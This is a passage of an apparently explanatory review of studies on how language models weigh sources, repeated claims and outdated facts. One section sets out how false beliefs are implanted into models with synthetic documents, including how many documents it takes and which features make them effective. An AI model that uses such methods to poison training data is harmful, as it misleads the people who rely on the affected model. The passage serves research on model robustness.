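| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% |

The model had no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports, or between social media and novels. Birth dates account for much of its preference for newspapers over novels and for correct spelling over bad spelling. Without them, the averages fall to 59.9% and 55.7%. For the person's major, the model slightly preferred the badly spelled version.

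The preference for newspapers over novels persisted (64.8%) when the test statements imitated a novel, so the style of the test did not explain it. Three other models, one English and two Chinese, also preferred newspapers to social media, at rates from 57.2% to 77.3%. Among Pythia models, this preference was stronger in larger models.

Li, Cao and colleagues also trained the model on one style at a time, with no contradictions, and found that it learned faster from newspaper and scientific prose. Formal text may simply be easier to learn from. Their sample newspaper biography opens with the date and place of birth, while the sample novel begins "Once upon a time" and takes longer to reach the same facts. Tokenizers also split misspelled words into unusual tokens. A model could therefore favour the clearer text without learning which kind of writer is more often right.

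### Trust as agreement with other text

Li, Cao and colleagues propose instead that a model may learn during pretraining that some features of a text, such as a newspaper style, go with claims that match the rest of the training text. It then learns more readily from new text with those features. In their view, a model would learn less readily from novels because claims in novels often conflict with the rest of the training text.

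To test this, they created features the model could not have learned in pretraining. The biographies began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from either group A or group B. The biographies described two sets of people.

- For people in the evidence set, one biography came from a group A newspaper and a conflicting one came from group B. The text also included further biographies with no source, *m* of which agreed with A and *n* with B.
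- For people in the test set, there was one biography from each group and nothing else.

When *m* and *n* were equal, the model had almost no preference on the test set. As the balance moved towards A, up to 9 to 1, the model increasingly favoured what A's newspapers had reported about the test people, even though each version appeared exactly once. The preference built up over about ten passes through the text. It also appeared when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model wasn't limited to memorising a list of trusted names.

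The model learned something about the sources from one set of people and applied it to another, which goes beyond counting how often each claim appears. As with the random tags, the position of the newspaper's name mattered. When Li, Cao and colleagues put it at the end of each biography, the model's internal activity no longer separated the two groups.

Li, Cao and colleagues then tried to change the model's original preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the evidence set supported both styles equally, and reversed when supporting biographies favoured the novels nine to one. Newspaper prose was as easy to read as before, so ease of learning can't fully explain the preference. These finetuning experiments on invented people show that agreement with other text can create or remove a preference, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no such experiment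 for pretraining, where the original preference arose.

### When credible names make no difference

Slocum and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on invented documents to study how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim. They call this method *synthetic document finetuning*. They first wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. Another model used this description to write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then revised them. For each claim, they usually finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

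The 24 false claims ranged from plausible recent events to violations of basic physics. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model could learn to repeat such a sentence without it affecting anything else, so Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test.

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
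- *Robustness* is whether the claim survives scrutiny. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.
- *Internal representation* is whether the model's activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claim and the fact it replaced.

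Most implanted claims did well on all three, apart from the most absurd ones. The probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. By contrast, a persuasive instruction in the prompt made the model use the claim in related tasks, but it often abandoned the claim when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that claims implanted with 10,000 documents each held up better when challenged than claims placed in the prompt, even after they trained the model to accept what the prompt stated.

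Slocum and colleagues also gave a reasoning model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, up to about 1,200 tokens to reason critically, but its acceptance of the false claims barely changed. In one case, it mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F. Models accepted the most implausible claims less consistently. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, also detected most of the false claims, though it missed the most plausible ones.

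To test whether credibility affected what the model believed, Slocum and colleagues had another model make small edits to the finished documents. Changing the people and institutions named made no difference, but replacing technical language with everyday wording reduced belief on some tests, especially one that presents the model with technical descriptions of both versions. That edit also made the documents more generic, so the drop may not reflect a loss of authority.

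A separate comparison started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world in places, referred to the claim vaguely and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly made training much more effective, while making the documents look realistic had far less effect.

The false claims typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), and less plausible claims needed more. These figures apply to finetuning concentrated on one topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that mixing in more unrelated text also affected how closely a model's answers matched an implanted claim, so the figures don't translate directly into how many web pages would mislead a model in pretraining.

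For the more plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues could replace many of the different documents with repeated passes over a smaller set, with little loss. For one of the absurd claims, however, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents twenty times each instead of 40,000 documents once. More varied documents also helped the model apply a claim in indirect tasks, though they made little difference to its answers to direct questions. Yet even the most varied documents all came from one invented description, so a careful reader who knew this would have counted them as a single source.

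The model's existing knowledge gave it some protection against false claims. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice test explained about 60% of the variation between claims in how well the training worked. How well a model resists a false claim seems to depend more on how strongly its earlier training contradicts the claim than on who asserts it.

### Can these results be reconciled?

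The experiments tested different things. In the studies with tags and invented newspapers, a short cue appeared in the same place in every document, and the model could learn the cue's track record from the same training run. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, the institutions were scattered through varied prose, and anything the model had learned about their reliability had to come from pretraining. A text that mentions a famous university may also have been written elsewhere. Unreliable pages cite respected institutions too, so the name alone may be a poor guide to whether a page is right.

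Slocum and colleagues also gave the model no opposing documents during finetuning. Source preferences matter most when sources disagree, and these documents conflicted only with what the model had learned earlier. Using 40,000 documents may also have hidden a small effect of credibility, if the model comes to believe a plausible claim by 10,000 documents whatever names they contain. Repeating the edits with a few thousand documents, and with a less credible source asserting the opposite, would show whether there was an effect that the original setup hid.

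The findings on style are easier to reconcile. Everyday wording weakened the implanted claims somewhat, and Llama 2 learned better from formal prose. Direct statements helped in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, and the formal biographies probably stated their facts more directly. Both results are compatible with models learning somewhat better from formal, clear text while responding little or not at all to the standing of the people named in it.

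### Truthfulness as a persona

A model might also group sources together instead of learning about each one separately. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that writers who tend to be truthful share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to predict their text may come to represent them as one type of writer, a truthful *persona*. Given a question, it would then infer which persona is likely to answer and continue the text as that persona would.

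They offer two pieces of evidence from Alpaca, a model finetuned to follow instructions. A probe of the model's activity while it processed a TruthfulQA question predicted better than chance whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was about 65%. They also finetuned the model on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 factually unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Finetuning on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come just from getting used to the format.

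The gain on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret because the benchmark has surface clues. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer, and a model could learn that from a few examples. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. But false finetuning lowered the score to 31%, which suggests that the training had changed something general.

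Joshi and colleagues then trained small models in an artificial setting where they controlled the sources, using arithmetic equations attributed to four invented agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, and they picked one at random to count as true. In one version of the training text, two agents usually used the true meaning of every operator and two usually used the false one. In another, each agent was truthful about different operators. Probes were much better at predicting whether a model's next answer would be true when the model had trained on the first version. Models could also apply what they had learned about a new agent to operators they had never seen that agent use, but they did so reliably only with the first version, where the truthful agents formed a group.

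Since the "true" meanings were random, only the label made the truthful group right in these equations. The model could learn that there are two groups and which agents belong to each. That would also be useful for predicting real text, but the model would still need some way to tell which group to follow. Joshi and colleagues ask whether the persona represents truth or only features that tend to accompany it.

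Other work suggests that models need not rely on style to tell true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that first memorises facts and then develops an internal signal for whether statements are true. The signal doesn't depend on particular words being more common in true text. But if it depends on memorised facts, it would presumably still favour claims that are stated often.

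*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examines whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. It gives a model examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false statement that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tests it on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following truth and following what sounds true, rather than improving steadily.

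*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises a more recent extension of the persona account to chatbots, the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues (2026). In this account, later training selects and refines an assistant character from the personas that pretraining produced. If that is right, later training could make a language model answer more like careful writers in general without correcting any individual claim. Its answers would then be only as good as the beliefs it associates with those writers.

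### Frequency one level up

If a model judges a source by how well it agrees with other text, the majority still decides, only now it decides which sources to trust instead of which claims to accept. A simple calculation shows when this helps. Suppose the majority of the text is right about a share *q* of yes-or-no questions, and a source is right about a share *t*, with errors that are independent of the majority's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

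*tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *t*(2*q* − 1).

As long as the majority is right more than half the time, a more accurate source agrees with it more often. If the majority is right on 90% of questions, a specialist journal that is right 98% of the time agrees with it on 88.4% of questions, and a forum that is right 70% of the time agrees on 66%. A model could learn from these rates of agreement to prefer the journal, and then follow it on a question where the journal is right and most pages are wrong.

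The calculation fails for sources that copy. A website that repeats whatever most pages assert is right only 90% of the time, but it agrees with the majority on every question, so it looks more reliable than the journal. The journal also looks less reliable each time it corrects a popular error. In a field where most pages are wrong, *q* is below one half, and the least accurate sources appear the most reliable even if none of them copy.

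Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that developers could teach a model which sources are reliable, perhaps by finetuning on carefully prepared text, but they warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could make bad sources look consistent. A source's record is more informative if it rests on evidence that repetition cannot supply, such as how its forecasts compared with what later happened. The demonstrations in Berglund and colleagues' design provide such evidence, because they show what a chatbot does instead of adding another description of it.

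Even a well-founded preference for a source might be outweighed if the opposing claim is repeated often enough. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, each test person had one biography from each group of newspapers, so the results don't show how many copies from the distrusted group would cancel the preference. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when the competing claims are in the prompt, simply repeating the less credible source can reverse a model's choice.

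## Can repetition in a prompt outweigh a credible source?

Many systems built on language models look up documents when a user asks a question and add them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The prompt then contains the competing claims, often with each source's name, so the model has a better chance of detecting copies than it had in training.

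### How reading differs from training

A model's parameters stay fixed while it reads a prompt. Its attention heads let it compare two reports word by word and look back at who wrote each one, but none of this lasts beyond the conversation. In training, each document slightly changes the parameters, and the model rarely sees two conflicting documents side by side. When a user later asks about a claim from those documents, the model can't go back to count the documents that made it or check whether they were copies.

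A finding about prompts may not hold for training. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested repetition in both. The model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after seeing one news report and 90% after seeing three identical ones. The researchers also trained a small Qwen2.5 model on a simulated stream of news in which each false claim appeared in one report and ten copies. The model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim only once, a difference that is not statistically significant. However, the training regularly replayed earlier claims, so the model saw even the claims that entered once more than one time, and the experiment doesn't show that copies are harmless in pretraining.

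### Government offices against social media users

Schuster and colleagues measured how much the name of a source affects a model's choice between two claims. They created 7,440 pairs of tables from descriptions of 373 invented people, places, products and other things. The tables in each pair conflict on one detail and agree on everything else. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and the other as 14 August 1987. The model answers a question about that detail by choosing A or B. Since Sarah Kim doesn't exist, the model can't know the answer from training.

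They invented the sources too, so that the reputation of a real newspaper couldn't affect the results. The sources were government offices such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. For each pair, they compared the model's answer with and without the names. The preference for a source is

P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

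where A is the answer that the source supports, and the probabilities of the two answers are scaled to sum to one. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% without names, and 65% when a government office supports A and a social media user supports B. Its preference for the government office is then 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this over all the pairs and showed the tables in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position.

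Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every model gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Overall, government sources ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations. That preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models were not just favouring large numbers.

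The invented sources have no record of being right or wrong, so the ranking can't show good judgement. The ranking presumably reflects associations from training, like Llama 2's preference for newspaper prose. It also differs somewhat from the models' direct answers. When Schuster and colleagues asked which of two sources was more credible, 38 of 195 comparisons showed a significant preference opposite to the model's behaviour.

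### Two users, or one user twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested three ways of giving the social media side extra support against a government office. For each, they measured how far the models' preference moved from its baseline, when each side had one table.

| Condition | Social media users | Copies of their table | Average shift, in percentage points | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
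| Two users in separate tables | 2 | 2 | 33.9 | Social media |
| The same two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 | Government |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 | Social media |

Showing one user's table twice reversed the preference for government sources in all 13 models, although the second copy had the same author and added no evidence. Naming a second user above a single table had little effect. A careful reader would ignore the second copy and give some weight to the second user, unless that user had copied the first. Repeating a table with no source also overturned the models' preference for named sources.

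Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking.

### Repeated words or separate entries?

Repeating a table instead of merging the copies into one entry adds both duplicate text and an extra entry to the prompt. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, show that the extra entry matters even when no text is repeated. They presented four small models with 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text increased the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Merging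 passages from four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. The two users who shared a table may therefore have had little influence partly because they shared an entry.

In other tasks, the number of named sources makes a large difference. Metales and colleagues asked models whether a claim was true after showing them news reports that supported it and none that contradicted it. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report, none after three copies from the same outlet, and 71% after three copies from different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21%, 62% and 90%. Llama responded only to the number of outlets, while phi4 also responded to the number of copies. Identical text in three newspapers is probably a reprint, so neither model was tracking whether the reports were independent. Both models accepted fewer false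 claims after ten copies than after three, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with repetition.

Repetition matters less when a model only has to find an answer. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked questions about fictional events and supplied up to five documents that all supported the correct answer. Adding exact copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve accuracy, but adding documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, improved it by 17% to 47%. Ross and colleagues point out that Schuster and colleagues used only exact copies and tested repetition only between contradictory claims, where it can act as a tiebreaker.

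Paraphrases of a single document can change a model's answer to a controversial question. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), four models received up to ten documents opposing their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Paraphrases of one document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. Writing quality may explain some of the difference, because another model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were web pages of uneven quality. When the prompt already included a document on each side, additional paraphrases lost their influence sooner. Distinct documents then kept more of their influence in the largest model, but not consistently in smaller ones.

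### When the prompt reveals the copying

Metales and colleagues also added a note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 still accepted about as many false claims as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 76% of them after three copies, but accepted none with the note. This is an overcorrection, because reprints support a claim as much as a single report does, and Gemini accepted 64% of the false claims after one report. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person.

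A test with an exact right answer gives a better idea of what the strongest current models can do. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) asked models for the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources each gave three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. They told the models exactly how the reports from each source depended on one another. Three agreeing reports from one source raise the probability from 50% to 86% if their errors are independent, but only to 65%, the same as a single report, if they are copies. At two intermediate levels of dependence, the three reports count as 1.70 and 1.27 independent ones.

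Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched those intermediate values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three exact copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, while GPT-6 Luna underweighted the reports at the intermediate levels. An instruction to count each source only once made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because both followed it and discarded good evidence.

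The strongest models can therefore weigh dependent reports correctly when they know how the reports are related. A list of web pages rarely includes that information, and the test did not ask models to infer it. Even so, the open models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments are much weaker than Opus or Sol, so current commercial systems may not fail in the same way.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

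Because instructions were not enough, Schuster and colleagues finetuned a model to give the same answer with and without repetition. They started with two copies of Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed while they trained the other, the student. Each training example had a plain prompt U, with one table on each side, and a prompt R that repeated one of the tables. The student's penalty was

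0.2 × KL(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + 0.8 × KL(teacher on U ‖ student on R).

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two models' answers. The first term keeps the student's answers to plain prompts close to the teacher's. The second term trains the student to answer a prompt with repetition the way the teacher answers the same prompt without the repetition.

Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 70% on the plain prompt. If repeating the other side's table lowers the student's probability to 35%, the second divergence is 0.25. If the student's probability falls only to 65%, the divergence is less than 0.01. The training therefore penalizes large shifts heavily and small ones very little. Afterwards, Schuster and colleagues trained the student for another 200 steps on the first term alone, to restore more of the original preferences.

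The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government offices and social media users. In the test, the student also received an instruction to consider credibility, so the results below reflect both the training and the instruction.

| Comparison | Shift caused by repetition | Preference for government without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points before, 9.6 after (down 79.2%) | 29.6 points before, 21.5 after (72.5% kept) |
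| Government against social media | 33.2 points before, 7.2 after (down 78.3%) | 3.4 points before, 9.1 after |

The method makes the model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because the student learns to keep the teacher's preferences whether or not the sources deserve them. The student may also learn to discount real agreement. After training, the model's responses to two users in separate tables and to two users above one table were more alike, which would be a mistake if two people had independently reported the same fact in the same form.

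The setting is also artificial. The repeated tables are identical, so software could delete the duplicates, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. Real pages rephrase, shorten and add to each other, and nobody has shown that the training would carry over to them. The models also had to choose between two letters without reasoning first. A separate test of source preferences added a "Can't be answered" option, and 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking, but that test didn't include repetition. Schuster and colleagues finetuned only one small model and used only English.

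Removing copies before the model reads them also works in more realistic text. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and used software to group the copies. When phi4 saw only one report from each group, it accepted 9% of the copied false claims, down from between 57% and 67%. When another model rewrote the copies and added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34%.

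### The illusory truth effect in people and models

Psychologists call the human tendency to believe repeated statements the illusory truth effect. The classic 1977 experiment, by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, found it for both true and false statements in sessions held two weeks apart. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which the average effect was half a standard deviation, and later work that found the effect even for statements people knew to be false. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which repetition also overrode the source's credibility in people.

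In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Participants first rated statements for qualities such as interest, then rated some of the same statements and some new ones for truth, on a scale from 1 to 6. For a statement in the middle of the scale, having seen it before raised the truth rating by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not rise in either group. GPT-3 had no memory between prompts, so the second prompt restated the earlier ratings. Griffin and colleagues considered finetuning the model on the statements instead, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school.

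Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, found no such uniform pattern in four newer models. Each model played a social media user reading five short news feeds, and one statement appeared in all five. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
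|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma showed a clear illusory truth effect, with repetition raising its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every quality, especially importance, which suggests a general response to familiarity. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5 nano's truth ratings and lowered its ratings of how interesting the statements were.

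All four models are small. The study also compared statements that appeared five times with statements that had not appeared at all, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of seeing a statement once. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves did.

Schuster and colleagues' 13 models also included Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and repeating a table reversed all three models' preference for government sources. Yet showing a statement five times in a news feed raised Llama's truth rating by only a tenth of a point. The effect of repetition therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a low score on a test of illusory truth doesn't mean that repetition will have little effect when sources conflict.

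## Can a model tell that a fact is out of date?

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 of its districts. Pages that place an address in Bình Dương province were correct until that day and are now out of date, because the province has become part of Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen (2026) used the reform to test 67 language models in *ViAdminShift*. When the world changes like this, good sources have given both the old answer and the new one, so a model can't choose between them by source quality and has to take account of time.

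Handling outdated facts requires three abilities. A model has to match each version of a fact to the period when it was true, so that it can answer a question about 2015. It has to identify the latest version. And it has to give that version when a question doesn't mention a date.

### Why the old version is more common

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Even when a fact changes before the cutoff, most of the text may still give the old version. Suppose a minister held office for eight years and a successor took over six months before the cutoff. If 100 new pages a month name whoever is in office, the text contains 9,600 pages naming the old minister and 600 naming the new one. A model that matches these proportions gives the successor a probability of about 6%.

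Copies of old pages further increase the share of outdated text in training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective cutoff of several models, meaning the date that a model's knowledge of a particular resource reflects. It was often earlier than the cutoff the developer reported, for two reasons. Deduplication software misses pages that differ only slightly, for example in their citation numbers, so many near-copies remain. Developers also get recent text from new releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but each release contains many much older pages.

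van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared such estimates with the real cutoffs of 13 models. The estimates were too early by 2.7 years on average. For RedPajama-7B, whose training text runs to June 2023, the estimate was June 2019.

Outdated facts aren't always repeated more often than current ones, though. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) point out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that the web keeps growing and that editors update old pages. Facts that were true only in the more distant past can therefore be rare too.

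### Does a model know when a fact held?

Nawaz Sharif was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) took a question about who held that office in 1992 and changed the year to 1970, 1995 or 2010. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters still answered "Nawaz Sharif". The researchers suspect that it ignored the year and gave a popular name.

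Wallat and colleagues then tested six larger or newer models, including GPT-4. The models lost 28% to 50% of their correct answers when a phrase such as "5 years ago" replaced the year, although all of them could do the subtraction. They lost 47% to 68% when the researchers reversed the question, for example by asking when Obama was president instead of who was president in 2012. When the researchers removed the year, the models still correctly answered more than half of the questions they had got right before. Some of those questions describe a single event and don't need a year, so a test made up of such questions would overestimate what a model knows about dates.

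Models do use the year in some cases. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer is Real Madrid but changes to Juventus if the year is 2020. They blocked parts of each model from reading the year and measured how much less likely the correct answer became.

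The year affects the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the model's representation of "Ronaldo" incorporates the year and begins to favour the club he played for then. From the middle layers onwards, the last position in the prompt also receives information about the year directly, and later layers use this to favour the right club. The model uses both routes for most questions.

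To test the first route, Niwa and colleagues copied the representation of the name from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another. This raised the score of the first year's club and lowered that of the second year's, while the scores of the player's other clubs hardly changed. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the models had learned something specific to this player in this year. But Niwa and colleagues kept only subjects for which a model gave correct and different answers for at least two years. Their results therefore show how models use a date when they answer correctly, but not how often they do so.

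### Putting dates into training

The simplest way to teach a model when a claim was true is to attach a date to each training text. Dhingra and colleagues further trained T5, an early language model, on a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018. They hid names and dates in sentences for the model to fill in, and put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each sentence. The prefix lets the model learn a separate prediction for each year, instead of dividing its probability between, for example, LeBron James's old team and his new one.

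They compared this model with one trained on the same articles without dates, and with a set of nine models, each trained on articles from a single year. The test used facts that change over time. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020, after the news text ends |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
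| Nine models, one per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, with dates | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are small but appear where one would expect. Compared with the yearly models, the model without dates did better on long-standing facts and worse on those that had held for less than five years. With dates, Dhingra and colleagues could add a new year's articles using a thirtieth of the training steps that retraining would need, and the model retained what it had learned about earlier years.

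However, the prefix gives the date of the article, and an article from 2018 may describe events from 2009. The method helps a model learn when facts held, but the person writing the prompt still has to supply a year.

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, separated the periods completely. They trained six small models, called experts, from scratch on successive two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about a given year, their system switches off every expert from a later period and combines the rest:

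P(next token) = *w*₁P₁ + *w*₂P₂ + …,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the experts' probabilities and the weights *w* add up to one. A question about 2016 then can't receive an answer that the system learned from text collected in 2020.

This alone does not solve the problem of outdated answers. Suppose a fact changed in 2023, and each expert gives a probability of 1 to the version in its own slice. If the experts are weighted equally, the new version gets a probability of one in six, because five of the six experts learned the old one. Faro and colleagues also trained a small network to set the weights based on the question. On their test of 10,063 questions about changing facts, the models with learned weights scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters and chose outdated answers less often.

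Separating the text lowers scores on general tests because no expert trains on all of it. The best version averaged 49.6% on eight such tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on everything. The slices are also based on when software collected a page, which can be years after somebody wrote it. Later slices can therefore contain old facts, though no slice contains facts from after its own period.

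Economists have a different reason to control the dates of a model's training text. A model that has read about a stock market crash can't be used to test fairly whether anyone could have predicted it. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of chat models, each trained only on text from before a given year, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. When asked to complete a list of American presidents, the models named the right president in 67 of 83 cases from before their cutoffs and in none of the 73 from after.

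The list also shows that a model's answers can lag behind a new fact. The 2009 model still gave George W. Bush as the president who took office in 2009, and Barack Obama first appeared in the 2010 model's answer. But the 2017 model already named Donald Trump, and the 2021 model named Joe Biden. The models from 2015 onwards again gave Bush for 2009, so some of the errors occurred because the models were weak. A Qwen chat model of similar size had trained on about 31 times as much text, and a judge preferred the answers of He and colleagues' models to Qwen's at most 17% of the time.

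A strict cutoff date excludes later text but keeps all earlier text. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, partly to keep out older meanings of phrases such as "running a program". Dates on documents can also be wrong. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

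### Does a model know which version is the latest?

A model might find the latest version of a fact by working out the current year and choosing the version closest to it. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a model's sense of the current year in two ways. The first uses verb tense, since the next word after "In 1960 there" is probably "was", and after "In 2040 there" it is probably "will". The *associative* current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are together more probable than past ones. Across 13 pretrained models, it was within 0.85 years of the cutoff on average. The *declarative* current year is the one a model gives when asked directly. Pretrained OLMo2 models gave scattered answers, averaging between 2011 and 2016, and settled on 2023 only after finetuning.

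A model can state the current year correctly and still use verb tenses that don't fit it. Van Adrichem and colleagues finetuned an OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters to take the current year from its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Among nine other recent models, the best matched its tenses to the year 53% of the time. Editing the parameters could change either the stated year or the tenses, but changing one barely affected the other.

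The models' choice of verb tense follows the phrase counts in their training text. In the first stage of OLMo2's pretraining, the frequencies of phrases like "In 2019 there was" imply that the current year is 2020. In the second stage, they imply 2024. The two models' associative years rose by two years at the same point. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover the current year from the facts a model gives, but could not do so cleanly. Knowing the year, in either sense, therefore doesn't ensure that a model's facts are current as of that year.

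Another possible clue is the order in which a model learned its facts. *Fresh in memory* found this order in a model's internal activity. A probe could distinguish facts learned in the first of six training stages from those learned in the last with over 90% accuracy. After further finetuning, the model itself could name a fact's training stage about 80% of the time.

This order reflects how the model was trained, not when each fact was true. Repeating an early training stage at the end moved its facts to the recent end of the line. Training on one stage for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its facts toward that end. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so a model may read a page from 2015 after one from 2022. If extra passes have the same effect in pretraining, an old fact that appears on thousands of pages could look more recent than a new one that appears on ten.

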